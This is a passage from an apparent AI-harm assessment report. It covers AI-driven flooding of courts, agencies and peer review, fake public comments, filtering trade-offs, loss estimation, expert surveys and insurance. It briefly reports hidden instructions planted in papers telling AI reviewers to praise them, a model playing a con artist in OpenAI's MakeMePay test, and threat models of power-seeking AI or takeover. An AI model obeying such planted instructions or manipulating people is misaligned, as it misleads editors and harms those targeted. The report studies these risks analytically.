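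As with extortion, developers can report only what they detect, and several of these operations had little reach partly because the companies shut them down early. The Breakout Scale is also limited here because it measures how far content spreads in public. A forged memo read by only four foreign ministers would score at or near the bottom of the scale, yet it could do more damage to an alliance than a million posts. For a small coalition, an assessor should find out which members received the claim, whether they raised it with the partner it was about, and whether any of them began preparing to leave.

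## Overloading courts, agencies and other institutions

Ministers who mistake a paid campaign for public opinion may leave an alliance, and officials who invite public comment on a rule can make the same mistake. AI also now lets people send these officials far more comments than their staff can read.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an institution as having three stages. At the input stage, people send in claims, such as lawsuits, benefit applications and comments on proposed rules. At the processing stage, officials sort the claims, weigh them and decide. At the feedback stage, officials publish their decisions and reasons, so people can appeal or vote for somebody else. The institution is accountable to the public only if each stage affects the next.

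### How lawful submissions do damage

Writing an appeal or a records request used to take an evening, and that effort kept the number of submissions near what staff could handle. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term "congested bureaucracy" for what happens when AI removes most of that effort but the agency must still by law process whatever arrives. Each person gains by sending more, but if everyone does so, everyone waits longer. Determined people can cause this without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

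Submissions can overload an institution even if none of them is false, so safer AI models would not solve the problem. An honest model could still write a million valid appeals. A long, well-argued letter also used to be evidence to officials that the writer cared enough to spend time on it. It is much weaker evidence if a chatbot wrote it, even when the agency has verified the sender's identity.

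The same paper calls it an "epistemic flood" when people can produce plausible claims faster than anyone can check and correct them. In March 2022, someone posted a crude deepfake of President Zelenskyy calling on Ukraine to surrender, and his government had to spend time rebutting it in the first weeks of the invasion. To correct a false claim, officials have to find its variants, trace the source, write a rebuttal and get it to the people who saw the original. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with jokes containing the correct facts. That can work for a few hoaxes a day, but nobody knows whether it would work for thousands.

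### A queue near its limit

Suppose an office can handle $\mu$ cases a week and receives $\lambda$ cases a week. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly and the office takes one case at a time, the average time a case spends there, in weeks, is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Cases arriving each week | Average time at an office that can handle 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 900 | 0.01 week (24 minutes of a 40-hour week) |
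| 990 | 0.1 week (4 hours) |
| 999 | 1 week |
| 1,800 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 800 cases a week |

If an office can process 1,000 cases a week, going from 900 to 990 new cases a week adds only 10% to the work but makes each case take ten times as long to resolve. At 1,800 new cases a week, the office has 8,000 unfinished cases after ten weeks, and a new claimant has to wait about eight weeks. If arrivals then drop back to 900, the office can reduce the backlog by only 100 cases a week, so it needs 80 weeks to clear it. Honest claimants wait just as long whether the extra cases are valid or fraudulent, provided that staff need the same time for each.

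Real offices can put urgent cases first, hire people and reject hopeless claims quickly. But many run close to capacity because spare staff look wasteful in a budget. An assessor should therefore find out how much spare capacity an office has before estimating how many extra submissions AI might bring.

### When staff use AI too

If AI doubles the office's capacity to 2,000 cases a week, it can keep up with 1,800 arrivals a week. The average case then takes 0.005 weeks, half as long as before arrivals increased.

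The gain may be smaller in practice. If an official still has to spend half of the original time deciding each case, software that speeds up the rest can at most double capacity. Submissions may also get longer. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a summary of a Guardian investigation, quotes the president of the Law Society of England and Wales as warning that a lawyer using their own judgement writes three pages where AI produces 60.

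Mistakes also bring cases back. If one decision in ten is wrong and the case returns, 1,800 new cases a week become a workload of 2,000, which leaves the office no spare capacity. Something like this happened in a Mississippi case about teaching in public schools. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the judge's law clerk had used AI to draft a temporary order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 a US appeals court cancelled a later injunction and sent the case to another judge.

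In that case, people could at least find the errors. "Unauditable authority" is Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' term for decisions that nobody can properly check. They give three causes that make one another worse:

- The explanation a model gives may not match how it reached its decision, and lawyers can't cross-examine a model as they would an official.
- Software can make millions of decisions, while appeals and inspections suit the pace of human caseworkers.
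- Trade secrecy and contracts can keep outsiders from examining the model.

Opaque AI decisions can hurt citizens who want to challenge a refused benefit and protect companies from regulators who need to reconstruct what happened. Human officials can be opaque too, but a court can order them to testify and punish them for lying.

The name-swapping check for biased supplier recommendations would also work on benefit applications. It may expose a biased rule, but a refused claimant also needs to know what happened in her own case. For that, the office needs to have recorded the information and the model version it used.

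Even a simple automated method can do damage when it is used to make a large number of decisions. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income figures to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients and left them to prove that they didn't owe it. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million.

### Public comments

Software that detects AI-written text can't distinguish fraud from error or honest use. Someone who sends comments in other people's names without their consent commits fraud, whether or not AI wrote the text. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's invented citation makes an error, and a tenant who asks a chatbot to put a real grievance into clear English uses it honestly. The software would flag the tenant and miss a fraudster who copies a form letter.

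The clearest case of AI-written comments in US rulemaking was a 2019 experiment by Max Weiss, a Harvard student. He used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments. People who later tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard the AI-written comments.

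A better-known case from California is much less clear, because nobody has confirmed that AI wrote the emails involved. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. In the updated version of the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), CiviClick's chief executive denies that AI wrote the emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* carries an earlier version of the article without the denial.

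The evidence of fraud is limited. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

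The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a modest influence could have mattered. The agency had expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths, so overloading an institution can lead to physical harm too.

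In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators recommended delaying similar rules, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a group accused of using AI to oppose the rules claimed victory. The accusation is weak evidence that the group used AI to write its comments.

Fraudulent mass comments can look like a genuine letter-writing campaign. In October 2026, New Mexico's attorney general reported on 17,419 comments about an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. According to *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026), about 60% contained the same supportive form letter, and about 4,700 others, mostly opposed, came from only 17 internet addresses. One computer sent 22 comments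 in the names of officials and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

Only about 2,000 to 2,700 comments fell outside the two large groups. But thousands of people can sincerely send the same letter, and a campaign website can forward real people's comments from one address. The attorney general did not say who was responsible for any comment, and Bowling reports no finding that AI wrote the comments.

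Fake comments were common before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that one student had sent 7.7 million of them with simple software. AI mainly makes it easier to vary the comments, so staff can no longer group identical letters and read only one, because each letter might contain a new argument.

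### Court filings

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely cited count of AI errors in court, is a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It grew from 1,352 cases in April 2026 to 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The count excludes invented citations that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

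New cases of AI hallucinations in court filings may have peaked, at least for now. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. The figures are compatible if the first quarter had unusually many cases, since the database's total keeps growing even when fewer new cases arrive. Better models and stricter judges could both explain a fall.

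Most of these cases look like mistakes. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who learned that his draft contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000. The lawyer was careless, but he apparently believed the corrected text was accurate. His opponent and the judge still had to check it, as someone had to in every similar case.

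Honest use may matter more for courts' workload. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share from people suing without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. The average number of these filings rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Total filings rose by only 2.9%, partly because slightly fewer people sued with a lawyer. That is far below the near-doubling of arrivals in the queue example, but judges may still need more time for a case in which nobody has professional help.

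The rise began to accelerate only after ChatGPT appeared, and it remained after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the pandemic and for differences between districts. This doesn't prove that AI caused the extra lawsuits. He examined two types of case more closely and estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints written without a standard form showed signs of AI drafting beyond the level expected from older complaints. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with these signs and 53.6% of the others, and the complaints with these signs won no more often.

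### Papers and peer reviews

Scientific journals and conferences depend on peer review, in which other researchers, usually unpaid, judge whether a paper deserves publication. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. Most of that growth probably reflects interest in the field, but AI also makes papers easier to write.

Reviewers use AI as well. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In late 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated, along with 1% of the papers. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding such text, and its software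 can make mistakes.

When a peer reviewer uploads a paper to an AI system and submits its answer as the review, the editor gets an opinion that was available without a reviewer. Using AI to tidy up the wording after reading the paper does no harm. Some authors have exploited reviewers' reliance on AI. In July 2025 Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, found hidden instructions in 17 papers telling AI systems to praise the work. These instructions work only if the reviewer leaves the assessment to AI, because someone reading the paper personally would not normally see or obey them.

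### People who were shut out before

The effort of writing a good letter also deters honest people. Someone who reads poorly, works two jobs or can't afford a lawyer may never appeal against a wrong decision. If an office refuses valid claims and hears few complaints, a jump in appeals may be the first sign that it has been failing people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that open consultations have long favoured organised and wealthy groups.

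Cohen-Sasson's results give this objection some support. The AI-like complaints came disproportionately from people with no earlier case in his sample, so they can't all be the work of a few habitual litigants. These complaints were dismissed at a higher rate, but nearly four in ten avoided dismissal, and some of those plaintiffs might not have been able to bring a case without AI. However, the growth in lawsuits did not closely track which groups had the least money, and a person who loses after trusting a chatbot's confident advice may be worse off than one who never sued.

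An assessor should therefore subtract the benefits of new, valid claims from the harm caused by delay. If AI brings an office 90 more appeals a week and half of them succeed, 45 people a week receive money the office owed them, while everyone else waits longer. The sensible remedy is probably more staff. If almost none succeed, a filter on appeals becomes easier to justify.

Institutions will probably adapt, as they did to printing and the internet, but that took decades, and a benefits office may have only months. How they adapt also matters, because most quick solutions exclude somebody.

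### Whom each filter would exclude

| Filter | What it would stop | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Comments in stolen or invented names | People without documents, and those who fear retaliation |
| Fee | Large numbers of cheap submissions | Poor people, and those with small claims |
| Random sampling | Attempts to win by volume | Anyone with an important fact whom the sample misses |
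| AI triage | Duplicates and obvious nonsense | People with unusual cases or unusual ways of writing |

Identity checks would help against frauds like those in New Mexico and perhaps California. A confirmation email would catch a fraudster who knows only a person's name, but not one who also supplies an email address he controls. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) describes a change that state officials made in August, two months before the attorney general's findings. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer personhood credentials, which would let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. These could protect a whistleblower if she can obtain one safely. Identity checks would not stop real people from sending many AI-written letters unless the agency also limited how many each person may send. In 2025, after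 one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health limited researchers to six a year.

Charging for comments in a public consultation would deter many residents with something useful to say, while a well-funded campaign could pay. At $5 per comment, the 20,000 emails in California would have cost $100,000, which is less than Chevron gave the Bay Area group. Fees make more sense in court if judges waive them for people who can't pay, although applying for a waiver means more paperwork.

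Surveying a random sample of residents is the best way to find out what the public thinks. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a campaign can't change the result by sending more email. Sampling the comments lacks this advantage because the sample would contain the same share of fakes as all the comments. Taiwan went further in 2024 and asked 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss deepfake advertisements. Their proposals led to a law, and advertisements impersonating public figures fell by 94% within a year. Courts can't use sampling because every claimant has a right to a decision.

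AI triage can group similar arguments so that staff read each one once, but it is unreliable for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Current detectors may be better, but rejected claimants still need someone to appeal to. An agency could check its software by having staff read a random sample of the letters the software rejected.

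For public comments, agencies would probably exclude the fewest people by surveying a random sample of the public and grouping the submitted comments by argument. The survey measures support, and the comments can still contain a fact that officials missed. Courts and benefits offices have fewer options, so they may have to spend more on staff.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these filters depend on officials wanting to hear from the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that officials may have less reason to listen over the longer term.

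People influence governments and markets partly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over most of that work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have little financial incentive to keep its citizens represented. Companies and agencies that insisted on using people would lose to competitors that didn't. The winners could then spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues think this could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future, without any AI system seeking power or any sudden disaster. At worst, people might be unable to obtain basic necessities, and the harm would then be physical too.

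An agency flooded with appeals might temporarily narrow the right to appeal. Protests and strikes can force it to reverse the change if it still depends on the public, but otherwise the restriction may remain in place.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support this argument with research finding that states that live mainly on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it remained democratic after finding oil. But it already had strong democratic institutions, so its example may apply more to rich democracies than to weak ones.

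Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies where officials still need most other people's cooperation, and that no one has seen a state that needs nobody's cooperation. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test before it is too late.

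The argument also requires AI to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, which has not happened. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall in that share would be a warning sign, especially if governments were restricting the right to vote, strike or appeal at the same time.

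## Estimating the likelihood and size of a loss

An assessor with a limited budget has to choose which harms to prevent first, which requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each one is and how large the loss would be. Many of these estimates will be guesses. Breaking a threat model into steps lets other people see where the guesses are and argue about them one at a time.

### From a threat model to a number

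Chin starts each model of a catastrophic AI risk with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that could help someone make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then uses a flowchart to fill in the steps between them, but doesn't attach probabilities to the steps, so an assessor has to supply them.

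The same method works for the forged payment instruction. The hazard is a tool that clones voices, the event is the transfer, and the consequence is the firm's loss. The assessor gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies them:

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\dots\times P(S_5\mid S_1,\dots,S_4)$$

The table does this for an imaginary large firm over one year, first with only the older methods of fraud and then with AI.

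| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters target the firm | 60% | 70% |
| They reach someone who can release payments | 50% | 60% |
| That person believes the instruction | 20% | 50% |
| That person skips the call-back | 50% | 50% |
| The bank can't recover the money | 60% | 60% |
| All five steps | 1.8% | 6.3% |

If a successful fraud costs the firm $2 million, its expected loss is $126,000 a year with AI and $36,000 without, so AI adds $90,000 a year. Attributing the full $126,000 to AI would overstate its contribution by 40%.

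The last two steps are the same in both columns, so an error in either changes both totals in the same proportion. AI therefore makes the loss 3.5 times as likely, whatever the true call-back rate. The relative effect of AI is often easier to estimate than the absolute chance of a loss.

Fraud would cause very large losses even without AI, and an estimate of the harm from AI has to subtract them. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute (UNICRI), cites an estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. If AI raised that total by 5%, it would add about $22 billion a year, even if criminals used AI at some stage of most scams.

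### How errors multiply

Few assessors could defend a figure as exact as 60%. Suppose the evidence for each of the five steps supports anything from 30% to 70%:

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.2\% \qquad\qquad 0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

The top of the overall range is about 69 times the bottom, although the top of each step's range is only 2.3 times its bottom. For the $2 million fraud, the expected loss could be between about $5,000 and $336,000 a year.

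Both extremes require all five guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, and every value between 30% and 70% is equally likely, there is about a 90% chance that the answer lies between 1% and 6%. But one person's errors are often correlated, since someone who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. The wide range is safer unless the estimates came from different people or were based on different kinds of evidence.

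Testing even one step narrows the overall range. Suppose the firm staged 100 fake calls and half of the employees skipped the call-back. The range for that step would shrink to roughly 40% to 60%, and the top of the overall range would be 44 times the bottom instead of 69 times.

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and got a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the six probabilities can produce a shift this large, since raising each by an eighth of its value is enough to double the result.

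### When steps are linked

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. One failed forecast proves little, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the fourth should be better than 50%.

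Multiplying the average success rates of a fraud's steps can underestimate the chance that the whole fraud succeeds. Suppose a fraud takes five steps, each of which succeeds 70% of the time at lax firms and 30% of the time at strict ones, and half of all firms are lax. Each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying five halves gives 3.1%. But 8.5% of frauds succeed, nearly three times as many, because almost all the successes happen at lax firms. A fraudster who has passed four steps is probably dealing with a lax firm, so the fifth step has a 69% chance of success rather than 50%.

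A long chain can also understate the likelihood of a harm because it leaves out other routes. A fraudster who fails by telephone may try a forged invoice. With four independent routes that each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%.

Some harms don't fit a chain. Chin distinguishes linear pathways from non-linear ones, where feedback or several small failures can bring down a whole system. A payment fraud is close to linear, while a bank run is non-linear because each withdrawal makes the next more likely. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to look for unsafe interactions between a system's parts.

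### Losses that an average hides

The fraud calculation treated every loss as $2 million, but real losses vary widely. Suppose an insurer records 1,000 frauds in a year. Of these, 989 cost $20,000 each, ten cost $1 million each and one costs $200 million. The average is about $230,000, although no fraud costs close to that amount, and the largest fraud accounts for 87% of the total. Someone who studied 100 of the frauds at random would have a 90% chance of missing the largest, and would then usually estimate the average at around $30,000.

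Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest loss, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly large losses become rare. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the average loss is $\alpha m/(\alpha-1)$. With a minimum of $10,000, an $\alpha$ of 1.5 gives an average of $30,000 and an $\alpha$ of 1.1 gives $110,000. The median rises only from about $16,000 to $19,000, so the two cases could look similar in a small sample. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and any estimate depends on the largest loss the assessor thinks possible.

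The largest events may not follow the pattern of smaller ones. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* discusses "dragon-kings", costly and improbable events that may in theory be predictable, including some cyberattacks and financial crises. If such events are predictable, a bank's share of uninsured deposits could predict a run better than a long record of small frauds.

An assessor can give the chance of exceeding several loss amounts rather than rely on the average, such as a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing more than $200 million. Readers who disagree about what counts as severe can then apply their own thresholds.

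### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities directly. Their survey was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity only of those within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

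For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of the severity scale, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
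|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

These were the five risks with the highest average severity. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

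"False information" here means falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk, as was fraud, which also covered blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating images. Neither disinformation nor fraud was among the top five risks for severity, and each had between a 5% and 10% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. Inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance even with mitigations, but most of that harm comes from job losses, which are outside this report's scope.

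The experts also named the three risks that worried them most, this time choosing from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and disinformation came third with 22.1%. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They judged AI's users and the general public to be the most vulnerable people, but gave most of the responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

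False information and weapons differ by only 0.05 in average severity but by more than eight percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the severity score is a weighted average of the levels, which can hide such differences. A risk with even odds of being "substantial" or "severe" scores 3.5, and so does one with even odds of being "minor" or "catastrophic". Using the scale's financial column, the first has an expected loss of at most about $5 billion and the second at least $50 billion. An assessor should therefore compare the chances of catastrophe rather than the average scores. However, the intervals around those chances overlap slightly for false information and weapons, and different groups of experts rated the two risks.

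### How far to trust the survey

The 95% intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how likely the experts are to be right. An average of 12.8% could mean that everyone chose about 13%, or that four-fifths chose 3% and the rest chose 52%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

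The researchers also warn that the panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. Each expert also rated the fields they had chosen to study. The mitigation scenario was deliberately vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

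The severity scale is another source of error because its levels don't match well across types of harm. In a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Experts may still have applied the new threshold differently. According to MIT FutureTech, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", which could mean one event or total losses over five years. One anonymous expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", a figure that looks like $100 billion spread over five years.

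Whether a catastrophe means a cumulative loss or a single event matters a great deal for fraud. The FBI labelled 4.3% of its recorded losses as AI-related. If that share applied to the $442 billion worldwide estimate, AI-related scams would cost about $19 billion a year, or $95 billion over five years. That total would almost reach the catastrophic level even if annual losses didn't grow, though it includes any thefts that would have happened without AI. No single AI-assisted fraud on record comes close to that level.

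Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier contests, put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. The survey's threshold was far lower, and a financial loss alone could meet it, so the different definitions could explain most of the gap.

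The tournament's AI specialists gave a typical estimate of 12% for the end of the century, and its superforecasters gave about 2%, which supports the worry that specialists overstate extreme risks. However, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so neither group has earned much trust on fast-moving questions about AI.

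Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, since a 20% estimate would pass it even if the platform's forecast were 2%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is a good reason to investigate these risks, but such frameworks work best with measured failure rates, and the survey measures belief. The survey is more useful for choosing which risks to study first than for calculating expected loss.

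### Harms that worsen one another

Many of the survey's 18 risks overlap or share causes, so combining them as if they were independent would be a mistake. With a 10% chance each, that method would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, a figure the experts never estimated.

Adding up separate harms can also underestimate the total. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to make the total much greater than their sum, and that the total could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

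The interaction comes mainly from harms that weaken society's ability to deal with other harms. Bales gives four examples:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens governments.
- Repeated attacks use up the money, staff and attention needed for other problems.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

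The harms can also form feedback loops. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation damages the economy and raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more willing to believe disinformation.

Bales argues only that such a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on cases that go badly. Harms can also reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation, and AI could make governments more capable. In the third and most speculative claim, Bales suggests that a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control or a takeover by AI. Someone estimating ordinary losses can use the second claim without accepting the third.

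The assessor can avoid double counting the interaction between two threats by listing it on its own line. Suppose a surge in false claims alone would cost a benefits office $200 million, and a surge in AI-written appeals alone would cost it $50 million. If both happened, the cost would be $400 million, because staff busy with appeals would stop checking claims. The interaction is the extra $150 million. If the fraud team and the appeals team each included it in their own estimate, they would report $350 million and $200 million, and the total would be $150 million too high.

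The interaction also needs its own probability. If the false claims have a 20% chance of happening, the flood of appeals has a 30% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 6% and the expected loss is $64 million. If the same cheap software makes both more likely, the chance of both might be 15%, which raises the expected loss to about $78 million.

For a loop, the assessor can estimate how much new harm each round causes. If an initial harm $H$ leads to a further harm of $rH$, and that to $r^2H$, the total is

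$$H(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{H}{1-r}$$

An $r$ of 0.5 doubles the harm, and an $r$ of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If $r$ is 1 or more, the harm grows until something stops it. Nobody has measured $r$ for the loops that Bales describes, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how strongly the total harm depends on $r$.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers' contracts are useful evidence because insurers must price uncertain losses and lose money if they get the price wrong. They generally need many similar risks that won't all produce claims at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistake. An insurer covering them all expects $100 million in claims a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, claims will almost never exceed $130 million. But if every firm uses the same model and it has a hidden flaw, there could be a 1% chance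 of $10 billion in claims. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer might not survive a year with $10 billion in claims.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In November 2025 the Financial Times quoted a specialist at Aon, an insurance broker, as saying that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single developer's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

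These exclusions suggest that insurers fear linked losses, but they don't show that the expected loss is high, because insurers also exclude risks they have too little data to price. Some insurers do offer cover where they can measure the risk. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots through Armilla, a company that tests AI models. Many firms can also buy insurance against impersonation fraud, but these policies often cap the payment at a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of what Arup lost.

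Loss models show how far an event that hits many companies at once could exceed what insurers can pay. In 2023 Lloyd's published a hypothetical scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with versions ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Cyber insurers collect roughly $15 billion a year in premiums worldwide, so covering just 1% of the $3.5 trillion would take more than two years' premiums. A faulty software update from CrowdStrike, a security company, caused a smaller loss across many companies in July 2024. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that it directly cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

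Insurance data is most useful for estimating losses from stolen money and interrupted business. When a firm's reputation is damaged, some policies pay for a public relations campaign or provable lost profits, but not for the public's lower opinion of the firm. Insurers don't ordinarily cover a broken alliance or a court's loss of public trust, because nobody owns an alliance or public trust and money wouldn't replace them. The lack of premiums for these harms is therefore not evidence that they are small or unlikely.

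## What current risk assessments cover, and how physical harm compares

AI developers choose which dangers to test for before they release a model, and they focus mostly on those that could kill people. Several now also list harmful manipulation, their term for strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour. This covers many attacks on public opinion, coalitions and reputations. But a developer can list a danger without measuring it, and OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is an example.

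### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could produce at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with an ordinary person |
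| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if every tracked risk was medium or lower after safeguards. A high score for persuasion alone would therefore have stopped a release.

OpenAI did run such tests. In one, MakeMePay, a model played a con artist and tried to get another model to hand over part of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 did well partly by asking for only two or three dollars. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had reached medium risk for persuasion. None reached high, so the release rule never blocked one.

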